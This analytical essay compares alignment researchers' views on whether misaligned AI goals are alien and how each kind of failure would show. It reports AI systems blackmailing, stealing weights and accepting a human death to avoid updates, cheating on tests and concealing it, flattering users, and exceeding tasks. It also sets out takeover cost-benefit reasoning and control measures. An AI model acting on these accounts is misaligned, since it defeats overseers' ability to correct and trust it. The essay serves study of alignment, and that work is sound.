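In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth applies point 33 to goals. He reasons that if an AI's concepts are alien, its goals will be in those concepts and will diverge from human goals in new situations. A clever AI would realise this, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions until it no longer needed people.

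Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes alien thoughts from alien wants. He has concerns about an AI's concepts, but "entirely separately" he doubts that current methods can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if its own concepts include a good enough match. He guesses that more of the disagreement is about this second problem. Wentworth answers that he shares this doubt and that his hopes mostly rest on other methods.

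### "Strange alien drives"

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In Carlsmith's summary, their main argument is that training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward, and that the world that best satisfies those drives is one humans would consider almost worthless. A superintelligence could take over and create that world, so they argue that it would.

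In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. They contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one that has "weirder and more complex drives", which coincide with helpfulness only under typical conditions.

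"Weird" describes what a drive aims at, while "complex" describes how many drives there are or how intricate they are. An AI could have either without the other. For example, a squiggle maximiser has a weird but simple drive. A nurse wants to help her patients, get home on time, keep her job and avoid the consultant she dislikes, so her drives are complex but not weird.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several explanations, which they call speculation, for why ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions. The model may pursue a particular kind of user satisfaction, which would be a distorted version of something people value. Or it may pursue an upbeat rhythm in users' replies, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. They think it more likely that the model pursues a mixture too peculiar and complicated for anyone to guess, which might involve non-human concepts. They also suggest that the model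 may know how to treat a vulnerable person when asked directly, but lose access to that knowledge six hours into a conversation.

They do not seem to mean incoherence when they describe a mixture. They suppose that the AI would like some other world even more than one in which it helps people, and only an AI with fairly settled preferences has a favourite world. Their conclusion depends on the AI's favourite world being bad for humans, not on any one drive being strange.

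### Pachocki's alien intellect

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), uses "alien" in the title of his warning, *An Alien Mind*, and again near the end, to describe an intellect that exceeds humanity's. He argues that AI comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so people can't assume that it holds human principles or "generalizes from them in a human-like manner".

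Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the task it has been set, which includes trying to understand what people want from it. It has value alignment if it holds high-level principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions conflict, when it meets an unfamiliar situation, or when someone tries to mislead it. He considers value alignment more important in the long term.

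An AI could fail at value alignment without having a strange goal. In Pachocki's example, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did not trick people into helping them but took other actions outside their task. These actions went against the spirit of values the agents had learned in other settings. A person who knew she must not trick a receptionist into handing over a key would probably infer she must not pick the lock either. The agents apparently did not extend the principle.

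Either a near-miss concept of permitted behaviour or a context-bound drive to respect limits could explain this. Pachocki doesn't choose between such explanations. He is concerned that developers can't be sure how an AI will extend what it has learned, and that concern applies to both.

He also describes a failure that is common in people. A model may have generally well-behaved thoughts, then go through a great deal of training that rewards it for achieving very hard objectives. It can learn to bend those thoughts as needed to reach its goal, as people do when they find reasons for what they already meant to do. The essay is mainly about unfamiliar ways of learning and an intelligence that is hard to compare with a person's, rather than the alien desires its title might suggest. Pachocki expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives, but he doesn't claim that these will be strange.

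| Text | What the author asserts | What the wording suggests | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's map of minds | Almost any mind is possible | Every kind of alien goal is possible | No particular kind |
| Bostrom | Intelligent agents can have goals with foreign content | Such goals are the ones to expect | A lasting goal of almost any kind |
| *AGI Ruin*, point 33 | AIs think in non-human concepts | Their goals may rest on such concepts | Thoughts that people cannot read |
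| *AGI Ruin*, points 16–21 | Training does not reliably instil the intended goal | Foreign content or near-miss concepts | A learned goal that diverges dangerously |
| If Anyone Builds It | AIs have weird and complex drives | A mixture of drives, some with foreign content | A favourite world that is bad for humans |
| Pachocki | AIs may not extend human principles as people do | Near-miss concepts or context-bound drives | Behaviour that developers cannot predict |

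### From strange thoughts to strange wants

Yudkowsky and Soares describe bizarre drives as a special case of AIs' "strikingly inhuman psychologies", and then list examples of such psychologies. But evidence that AIs have inhuman psychologies need not show that they have bizarre drives. The website also refers to AIs that fail to understand sentences without punctuation, an unusual weakness that reveals very little about what those AIs want. The charge of conflation is fair here, because Yudkowsky and Soares offer such oddities in support of a theory about drives.

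Wentworth's argument has a premise that theirs lacks, that an AI can only state a goal in the concepts it has. If nearly all of an AI's concepts are alien, its goal will probably involve some of them. If only some are alien, whether its goal involves them depends on which ones they are. For example, an AI might think about particle physics in ways no human could follow and still have an ordinary concept of honesty. Yudkowsky expects roughly the opposite, because he thinks concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind will differ most.

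### From a worthless future to a foreign goal

LessWrong Wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer* defines a squiggle maximizer as an AI that values something humans would consider almost worthless, then describes goals that are "completely alien to ours". From these descriptions, readers could naturally assume that an AI that created a worthless future must have wanted something no human wants.

Strange weighting could produce the same future. The hospital assistant that spent all twelve hours on treatment valued only things that nurses value, and Yudkowsky's own example of a mind without boredom has nearly all human values. Someone who saw only the result could not tell whether the AI had a foreign goal or a familiar one with an important part missing.

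Even a goal as familiar as maximizing pleasure, which some philosophers defend, can have this result. In an essay on how people should treat agents with different values, Carlsmith points out that a classical utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, kill everyone. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the utilitarian would use their atoms for something that produced more of it.

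Carlsmith also imagines the reverse case, a group of people who are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but who mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. Their goal has foreign content, but their neighbours are no worse off than if the group collected stamps. They differ from the paperclip maximiser in that they respect other people's lives and property.

Yudkowsky expects a foreign goal partly because training shapes an AI's goals crudely. He would be making this mistake if his only reason were that the future would be worthless.

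### The online list of odd behaviours

The cases that Yudkowsky and Soares list on the website are the clearest examples of inferring a drive too quickly from bizarre behaviour. They write that the cases look just like what the theory of alien drives predicts, but many look at least as much like the result of familiar motives, acting or mistakes.

An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and left itself secret notes. Anthropic reported that the final version generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself. But when it had none, and its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, it sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal its own weights, the numbers that make up its network. These actions were rare. In another of Anthropic's tests, nine out of ten models were willing, or acted as if they were willing, to let a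 person die to avoid an update. A wish to survive, which people also have, would explain such behaviour. Almost any other goal would also explain it, because an AI that no longer exists can't pursue its goal.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by returning the answers that the tests expected instead of solving the problem. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Schoolchildren cheat in similar ways, but this case is still better evidence than the blackmail, because later experiments found that some models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. If a model pursues the score for its own sake, that goal has foreign content.

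ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, but flattery is a familiar human way to win favour. xAI's model Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Antisemitism is a human ideology that the model could have learned from human writing, and the name suggests that it was playing a villain.

Yudkowsky and Soares pay most attention to the cases where chatbots encouraged delusions. A model will say that such behaviour is harmful and then do it anyway, so carelessness about facts can't be the whole explanation. These cases are therefore evidence that knowing what is right differs from acting on it. They could still come from an ordinary goal of pleasing the user that puts far too much weight on agreement. In one case, members of an online group suggested that they were cosmic deities, and a chatbot played along and encouraged them. According to an account the website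 quotes, someone had instructed the bot to blur the line between reality and fiction.

The website's second list contains stranger items. In one, two copies of Claude Opus 3 were left to talk to each other and wrote what Yudkowsky and Soares call gibberish. The gibberish may not come from any drive. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a small oddity can grow without either copy trying to amplify it. A model that tried to steer conversations with ordinary users toward the same material would be better evidence of a drive.

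Other models have claimed to feel hunger, claimed to remember a holiday with an ex-wife, or told a user that he was the only person they had ever loved. These remarks are bizarre from a machine but very common among people, whose writing the models learned to imitate. Similarly, a model that invents a plausible book title because it hasn't learned the real one is making an error, or giving the sort of answer the user seems to expect.

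The website also mentions SolidGoldMagikarp, a string that made some older models respond oddly. The string was a single unit in the models' vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in their training text, so they had learned almost nothing about how to use it. This can explain the odd responses without assuming that the models had a drive to produce them.

Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model ignore its rules. In the website's example, a DeepSeek model gave instructions for making an illegal drug. This shows the model follows its rules in some contexts and not others. But it was doing what the user asked, so the motive that overrode the rules could be helpfulness.

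Two items fit the theory better. GPT-5 sometimes wrote tortured, obscure prose that other language models judged excellent. The models may share a near-miss concept of good writing, which agrees with human judgement about most texts but also includes some that a human reader would reject. If AI graders rewarded such prose during training, GPT-5 could have learned to aim for it. A human novelist can also be proud of bad writing, but it would be odd for so many independent readers to make the same mistake.

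The other is an anecdote about the video game Minecraft, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to protect players from threats by repeatedly walling them into a small box. Protecting people is a human aim, so this could be strange weighting, with no weight on letting the players move around. The model might also have misunderstood what the players needed. Someone could distinguish the two by explaining to the model that the box was a nuisance and seeing whether it stopped building one.

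Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory of alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The list is strong evidence that it isn't easy, but that does not make it strong evidence for alien drives, because AIs could instead have familiar motives that nobody intended.

A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose that the three theories start out equally likely. Suppose also that an AI would resort to blackmail in some test with a probability of 50% if it had alien drives, 50% if it had familiar but unintended motives, and 5% if it were easy to make AIs nice. After someone observes blackmail, the probability of easy niceness is

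0.05 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.05),

or about 5%. The other two theories each have a probability of about 48%, so they remain exactly as likely as each other. Only a behaviour that one of them predicts better than the other, such as GPT-5's prose, can separate them.

Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about alignment often count each alarming incident as a sign that alignment is hard, without counting the absence of more incidents as a sign that it is easy. If bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is evidence about how hard alignment is, then good behaviour there is evidence too.

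Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by saying that developers repeatedly train models to seem friendly, so an AI with almost any drives would seem friendly in ordinary use. They add that a model which plays a grizzled sea captain does not become one. This is a sound reason to discount a model's assurances that it is kind, but it is an equally sound reason to discount Grok's announcement that it was MechaHitler. They acknowledge these difficulties, calling language models "noisy sources of evidence" and saying that they offer role-play only as one simple alternative to taking the AI at its word. But the conclusion they draw from the list is firmer than these qualifications allow.

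### From many drives to alien drives

The paperclip maximiser has just one drive. An AI with a mixture of drives is more like a person in this respect, because humans want many things, such as food, company, sleep and justice, and often can't say how much of one they would give up for another.

The comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use on the website, has the same difficulty. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but people acquired other drives and eventually invented birth control. If training resembles evolution, AIs will acquire drives that their developers did not intend. It does not follow that humans will lack those drives, because the drives that evolution produced by accident are the human ones.

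In one important step of their argument, the number of drives matters more than their strangeness. Carlsmith quotes the book's claim that an AI with a great many complicated preferences will probably have an open-ended one, which nothing could fully satisfy, so that the AI would always have a use for more matter and energy. Suppose that an AI has n preferences, and that each has an independent probability q of being open-ended. The probability that at least one of them is open-ended is then

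1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5%, an AI with one preference has a 5% chance of wanting more without limit, and an AI with fifty has a 92% chance. The formula doesn't depend on what the preferences are for, so a person with fifty ordinary wishes would have the same chance. Many people do have a wish that nothing would fully satisfy, such as to know more or to relieve suffering.

Carlsmith objects that an AI with alien motives need not have many of them, and he finds no strong argument in the book that it will have many. He adds that one open-ended preference is not enough to make an AI try to take over, since the AI's other motives might outweigh it.

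Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they never meant the number of drives to show that the drives are strange. On this reading, training makes the drives strange, and having many of them makes it likely that at least one is open-ended. That argument would be coherent, but the phrase "weirder and more complex" makes it hard to see that the two claims need separate evidence.

### Close misses and wild ones

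Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways an AI's goal could be wrong. It could be a close miss, where the world the AI most prefers is nearly the one its developers hoped for, or it could contain a term whose maximum is far from anything they hoped for. He says current technology is too crude to produce close misses.

Suppose the hospital's developers want contented patients, but the assistant learns to value messages of thanks. The two goals seem close on an ordinary ward, where contented patients send most of these messages, but a program that sent them all day to an empty building would maximize their number. By contrast, an assistant that wanted contented patients but gave them slightly too much sleep would only slightly miss the developers' goal.

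This distinction answers part of the charge that Yudkowsky infers a foreign goal from a worthless future. He expects goals with distant maxima because he thinks developers can't aim an AI's goals precisely. That belief could be wrong, but he doesn't infer it from the kind of future that would result. He also says in the introduction to *AGI Ruin* that he doesn't mean matching "exact human values" when he calls alignment lethally difficult.

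*Why no interesting unaligned singularity* reports that someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that had killed everyone would still be the boring paperclip kind, or whether its network might contain a jumble of values that humans would find amusing or cool. He expected the boring kind and added, "That's not how anything works." The post expresses puzzlement at his confidence and asks what rules out a near miss that keeps some of what people care about.

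The post takes its answer from a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that a simple optimisation process settles on the first goal that works reasonably well. Evolution, for example, gave animals a desire for sex because a reptile can want sex but can't want to spread its alleles (gene variants). The post's author adds that a goal close to human values would be very complicated and that many simpler goals would do as well in training, so training would be very unlikely to find the complicated one by luck.

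Commenters disagreed. One compared AI to a Mars rover, which is quite likely to miss Mars by a little because engineers aimed it at Mars. The author replied that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goal until they released it, in which case its apparent goal would not reveal its real one. The commenter thought developers would probably have a way to prevent this, or that training might shape the AI's goals before it was clever enough to deceive anyone. Another commenter noted that many people want children for their own sake, which is fairly close to what evolution selected for. A third disputed the claim that real training just favours the simplest goals.

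The comparison with reptiles also fits language models badly, because the models already have concepts such as honesty when developers start rewarding them. Developers may still be unable to make a model care about honesty, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky emphasises.

A goal can be close to the intended one in one sense and far from it in another. Reducing Suffering, a website about preventing severe suffering, gives the example of an AI that contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, but maximises −V because the sign was reversed. The AI has only human concepts, and its goal differs from the intended one by a single minus sign, but it would aim for the worst world it could create. Yudkowsky's close misses are therefore best understood as close in the resulting world, not in the code or the AI's concepts.

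### Does the label matter to the argument?

Yudkowsky and Soares may also believe that every kind of alien goal would end equally badly. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes two ways a superintelligence might be safe. It could want exactly what humanity would want after ideal reflection, or it could be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and does not seize control, even though it doesn't share human values exactly. He thinks developers are on course to achieve neither. If an AI that meets neither condition is deadly whatever it wants, people who warn about it have little reason to sort its possible goals into kinds.

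This defence works for their conclusion but not for all their evidence. Flattery and blackmail are good evidence that AIs have goals nobody intended, but the claim that AIs have strange alien drives needs evidence of something stranger than flattery. The charge of conflation is fair for the website, where they use the same cases to support both claims.

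## Does the kind of alienness matter for safety?

Sorting an AI's possible goals into kinds would be of little practical use if a superintelligence with any of them would destroy everything people care about. Carlsmith thinks this idea lies behind the warnings about alien drives. In his more general version of the argument, a superintelligence whose motives were not exactly right would take over and create a world almost worthless to humans.

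### The case that any wrong goal is fatal

The argument is the same whatever went wrong with the motives. Few humans would care which of the hospital assistants controlled the whole future. One might fill it with monitors that show low pulse readings, another with creatures in a condition that has no name, and a third with serene people who die young.

The argument applies less easily to an AI with no stable goal. An assistant that conceals test results by chance doesn't want any one world most, unless it later settles on one. An assistant whose drives depend on context might want one world when patients text it and another when they speak to it.

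Yudkowsky and Soares return to the mind that lacks only boredom in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think such an AI is likely, because engineers who could instil every other value could probably also stop the AI while its values were still incomplete. They also deny that developers would have to list every human value and its exact weight. They think an AI could in principle want to do what people mean, but that current techniques are far too crude to produce one.

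Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about an AI that cares slightly about people depends on the AI having the wrong concept of what it cares about, not just giving it little weight. Suppose one of the AI's millions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want", and it spends a billionth of the universe's resources on this. If it meant what humans mean by those words, people would have trillions of stars. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would mean something slightly different, which might leave people with nothing. For example, it might count nematode worms as people, or grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.

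Yudkowsky and Soares use a mathematical argument to explain why small errors would have such large effects. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, they quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. If the objective and the constraints are linear, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the range of allowed options. The ward assistant that spent all twelve hours on treatment chose such a corner. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much the same in more general cases, but the assistant whose values had diminishing returns divided its time. Carlsmith finds their argument insufficient, though he accepts its conclusion for AIs that optimise the long-term future very hard.

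### One drive without limit

An AI has a reason to take over only if more power would help it get something it wants. It therefore matters whether any of its drives are open-ended, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of its many drives would be. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they compare a diver's desire for oxygen, which is satisfied once there is enough air, with a desire to improve the world, which has no such limit, so someone with both desires can never be fully satisfied.

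Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer to Carlsmith's objection that an AI need not have many drives. They think even one simple goal could be open-ended. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could use more energy to make sure it was red, then build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

Carlsmith's other objection was that the rest of an AI's motives might outweigh an open-ended one. He considers four factors: how much the AI wants the power, how content it is with the best option it has without going rogue, how averse it is to the methods it would need, and how much it fears failure. A rough version of the comparison is that an AI will attempt a takeover if

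p × gain > (1 − p) × loss + reluctance,

where p is its chance of success, the gain is measured against its best permitted option, and reluctance is its aversion to the methods.

Suppose the car is already red, the AI is 99.9999% sure it will stay red, and people will repaint it blue if a takeover fails. The AI can gain at most a millionth of what it stands to lose, so even with no reluctance to take over, it should try only if its chance of failure is below about one in a million. If a takeover were certain to succeed and had no downside, almost any gain would make it worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that the AI will be in this position. He doubts this will be true of AIs with intermediate abilities, and he hopes those AIs will help make later systems safe.

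These AIs may still be ambitious for ordinary reasons. The possibility Carlsmith takes most seriously is that developers may make AIs ambitious on purpose, because customers want systems that pursue results over several years. An AI told to earn as much money as possible by 2036 has a reason to seek power, even though the goal is a human one.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI whose goals could be fully satisfied might still be deadly. Humans endanger chimpanzees mainly because they want land and wood, not out of hatred. An AI that needed only one solar system might use ours, or remove humans to prevent them from building a rival AI.

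Some drives may take few enough resources that developers could satisfy them. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research proposes that developers satisfy such drives as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and its usefulness doesn't suffer. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant wanted one low pulse reading, the hospital could let it have that reading on a spare monitor. The main drawback is that an AI with another, more ambitious drive could then concentrate on that one. The article compares this to feeding subjects who want to overthrow their rulers. The proposal therefore depends on whether a drive can be satiated, which is a different question from whether it is alien.

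### Recognising a cat and making the perfect cat

Carlsmith thinks an AI can be alien but safe, mainly because he suspects that some uses of a concept require a much closer match to the human concept than others do. For example, an AI may need a much more human-like concept of a cat to search for the most cat-like image possible than to pick out the cats from a set of unfamiliar photographs.

Suppose that one in a million pictures without a cat gets a higher score from an image classifier than any picture of a real cat. Among a hundred pictures without cats, the chance of finding one of these errors is about one in ten thousand. Among a billion, there will be about a thousand, so a program that looks for the highest score will almost certainly choose a picture without a cat, even though the classifier is the same.

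It is less clear what a language model would treat as the perfect cat. Carlsmith reports that models draw quite reasonable cats when asked for a maximally cat-like image. Researchers could instead adjust an image step by step to raise a network's cat score. Carlsmith leans towards this second test because asking a model may not reveal which image it would score highest, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

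He compares recognising cats with a task that matters more for safety, in which an AI identifies which of its options fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one of them. If it has learned to do this well in training and isn't pretending, he sees no obvious reason why it should handle new options worse than a classifier handles new photographs.

The AI that cares about schmonesty, the near-miss version of honesty, could reject any plan it considered unschmonest and choose among the rest on other grounds, as an honest person rules out lies without looking for the most honest sentence possible. Schmonesty would then need to agree with honesty only about the dangerous plans the AI actually considers. Even trying to be as schmonest as possible need not involve taking over the world.

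But it matters where the two concepts diverge. If an engineer asked the schmonest hospital assistant whether it had copied itself to another company's computers, the truth might be very grave news, so the assistant could falsely reassure the engineer that everything was normal and still be schmonest. An AI whose concept differed from honesty only in jokes and birthday surprises would be much safer, although its concept would also be a near miss.

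### Why a refusal can tolerate error

Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to shape the whole future without correction. Such an AI would need far more exact motives than one that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, which is the kind Carlsmith would rather build. Refusing to go rogue includes not resisting shutdown. Carlsmith points out that an AI with perfect long-term values would have much the same reasons to take over as one with bad values, though it would do better things after taking over.

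*Safety first* gives an example of how a limit can be easier to specify than a goal. People can protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if they know nothing about music. If their meter might read five decibels too low, they can set the limit at 75. They can't allow for error this way when they ask an AI to compose the best possible music, because its mistakes affect what it aims at.

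Like loudness, a rule against lying or resisting shutdown may have room for error, though it is harder to measure. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but none that slightly wrong rules for refusing dangerous actions would probably lead an AI to seize power. His view that such rules are less fragile also rests on argument, not experiment.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) considers AIs that follow deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules as well as by their results. He argues that being moral is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be safe. Developers who want an AI to refuse certain actions for safety should therefore test whether the refusals prevent disasters, not just whether they are morally justified.

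### Ways around a rule

A planner that pursues an outcome may find a harmful way to achieve it that its rules do not forbid. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which alters events to bring about whatever its user specifies. The user wants it to get his mother out of a burning building. If he forbids it to do this by blowing up the building, she falls from a window and breaks her neck instead.

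Carlsmith accepts that this is one of the main difficulties with AIs that pursue long-term results. He adds that it would arise even if the AI's rules matched human moral ideals perfectly, because a powerful enough AI might find a way to take over without breaking its rules. Alien concepts make the problem worse by adding gaps that people cannot foresee.

Other protections can make an imperfect rule much more useful. Suppose a rule has a 99% chance of blocking each dangerous route, independently of the others. If the AI has a thousand routes, about ten will remain open, and it needs only one. If developers have already removed all but three routes by restricting what the AI can access, the rule has a 97% chance of blocking all three. Real gaps may not be independent, since one misunderstood concept could open many routes at once.

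One commenter on Carlsmith's essay also expects that training for difficult tasks will direct an AI's main planning toward outcomes and leave its rules superficial. The AI might learn that it should not think disobedient thoughts, but not care about what the rules protect. The commenter contrasts this with people, who often follow norms because they want to see themselves as good.

One proposed solution is to make accepting human control the AI's only goal, instead of a limit on other goals. The alignment researcher Max Harms argues that this would remove the AI's reasons to resist. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has tested this idea.

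A wrong rule may be hard to correct later. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares changing an AI's goal to offering someone a pill that would make them enjoy murder. They would refuse it because they don't want the murders to happen, even though they would be happy with the result. An AI would have the same kind of reason to prevent its developers from changing a goal they considered a mistake.

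Researchers also disagree about how unfamiliar an AI's situation will be when it first has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence will constantly face choices unlike those in its training, because it will invent new options, as people invented ice cream. Carlsmith thinks developers could narrow this gap between training and later choices. They could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more access. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the AI could not tell the dangerous cases from the ones they were checking.

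Experiments support parts of both positions. Image classifiers often classify new photographs correctly even though they use patterns people can't see. But Claude Mythos 5 was hardly any more likely to stay within its cybersecurity exercise when it had clearer evidence that the internet was real. Neither result shows how a superintelligence would behave. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to refuse power when their drives are strange, and he wants early AIs to help find an alternative quickly.

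### How each kind would fail

If a failure doesn't lead to immediate takeover, developers have time to find out what went wrong and try to fix it. The best fix depends on the kind of error.

An AI whose goal has foreign content would fail competently and repeatedly. The assistant that wants low pulse readings might sedate patients who don't need it, or attach the monitor to something that always gives a low reading. People could predict such behaviour fairly well once they had guessed the goal, but before then the AI's record might look excellent. The obvious repair is to change the training target, in this case by rewarding recovery instead of a reading that usually accompanies it. This won't be enough if the reward was already correct, as it was for the CoinRun agents, which needed training levels with the coin in new places.

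A near-miss concept would cause unexpected failures. The assistant that thinks patients are well if they feel well would manage most wards properly, but it would let a man's blood pressure tablets run out because he felt fine. Human intuition would be least useful in these cases, because people would be predicting from their own concept. Developers could look for edge cases, then train the AI on the ones it got wrong. Carlsmith recommends keeping some of these tests out of training, since an AI may otherwise learn the answers without learning the concept. He thinks deliberate testing could easily have shown that early humans didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. But training on edge cases works only if testers can find them, which is hardest for concepts too complicated for people to learn.

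If an AI gave its values strange weights, this would show when the values conflicted, especially if the stakes were unusually high. An assistant might spend years telling small lies to prevent distress before it concealed a cancer diagnosis. People could recognise what it was trying to do and estimate how much of one value it would give up for another, although in language models these measured rates often change from one task to another. The repair is to correct the trade-offs without giving the neglected value unlimited weight. Carlsmith notes that an AI with several absolute rules may face a situation where every option breaks one of them, unless doing nothing is always allowed. Training on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly changed a small model's stated preferences, but only in hypothetical cases.

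A context-bound drive would produce clusters of failures. A thousand hospitals might use copies of the same assistant safely until they all adopted a new messaging system, and then every copy might begin to conceal bad news. People could predict these failures well in settings they had tested, but not in new ones, so developers would need to cover a wider range of situations in training. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests including tasks where the crucial safety information appears much earlier, or where the AI has to look for it. Many coding exercises are less useful for this because they allow retries and provide plenty of context. The suggestion is untested, but Vaid's experiments on cheating show how much a single sentence of context can matter.

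Incoherent behaviour would look like a series of accidents. A hospital could not predict which patients would receive a false reply, but it could estimate how many would. Independent checks would reduce that number. If each copy of an assistant gave a false reply 1% of the time, and errors were independent, a majority of three copies would do so only about 0.03% of the time. Voting would not help if the copies shared a goal that led them to lie, because all three would give the same false reply.

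| Kind | How failure would look | How predictable it would be | Main repair | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign content | Steady pursuit of the wrong object | Good once someone identifies the goal | Different training target | New coin positions redirected game-playing agents |
| Near-miss concept | Sudden errors in unusual cases | Poor near the concept's edges | Tests at the edges | Classifiers use patterns people can't see, but these were not motives |
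| Strange weighting | A familiar value sacrificed when values conflict | Fairly good if the weights are stable | Corrected trade-offs | Retraining changed hypothetical choices |
| Context-bound drive | Many copies fail in the same setting | Good only in tested settings | Wider coverage of situations | Changing instructions and examples changed how often agents cheated |
| Incoherent behaviour | Scattered accidents | Rates, but not individual cases | Repeated attempts and independent checks | Averaging answers reduced variance |

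The experiments in the last column support parts of the repairs, mostly in small or artificial settings. None shows that a repair would work on a superintelligence that was trying to defeat it.

### Accidents or steady pursuit?

The most important repairs depend on which failures are likely. Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal, mainly because errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. They also argue that a language model is not naturally an optimiser and has to be trained to behave like one. Small mistakes can therefore accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

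Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, considers inconsistent failure a much better situation. He expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. This is a reasonable argument for measuring, but he is still extrapolating from results on exams, coding tasks and small networks to systems nobody has tested.

Inconsistent AIs could also be powerful. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* discusses Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. By this measure, an AI with a total ability of 100 that used 30% of it coherently would be more effective than one with a total ability of 20 that used 90%, with a score of 30 compared to 18. Similarly, a large company is often less coherent than it was with ten employees, but it can do far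 more damage.

Developers' efforts may also make the measured trend obsolete. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods, which requires coherent action. Sohl-Dickstein replies that companies are trying to reduce total errors, not to change the share that comes from variance. So that share could stay high while failures became rarer.

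The forecast has an important exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = failure to meet the training objective + error in the objective itself.

Greater capability may reduce a model's variance and its other bias, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the bias that comes from an error in the objective. Suppose that error always adds 0.1 of bias. A weak model has another 0.5 of bias and a variance of 0.64, so its total error is 0.6² + 0.64 = 1, and 64% of it is variance. A much better model has no other bias and a variance of 0.0025. Its total error is 0.1² + 0.0025 = 0.0125, and 80% of it comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective.

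Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious errors of this kind, so their measurements do not show how common such errors are. OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to side with its grader during training, which is the kind of steady, trained-in motive that their exception describes.
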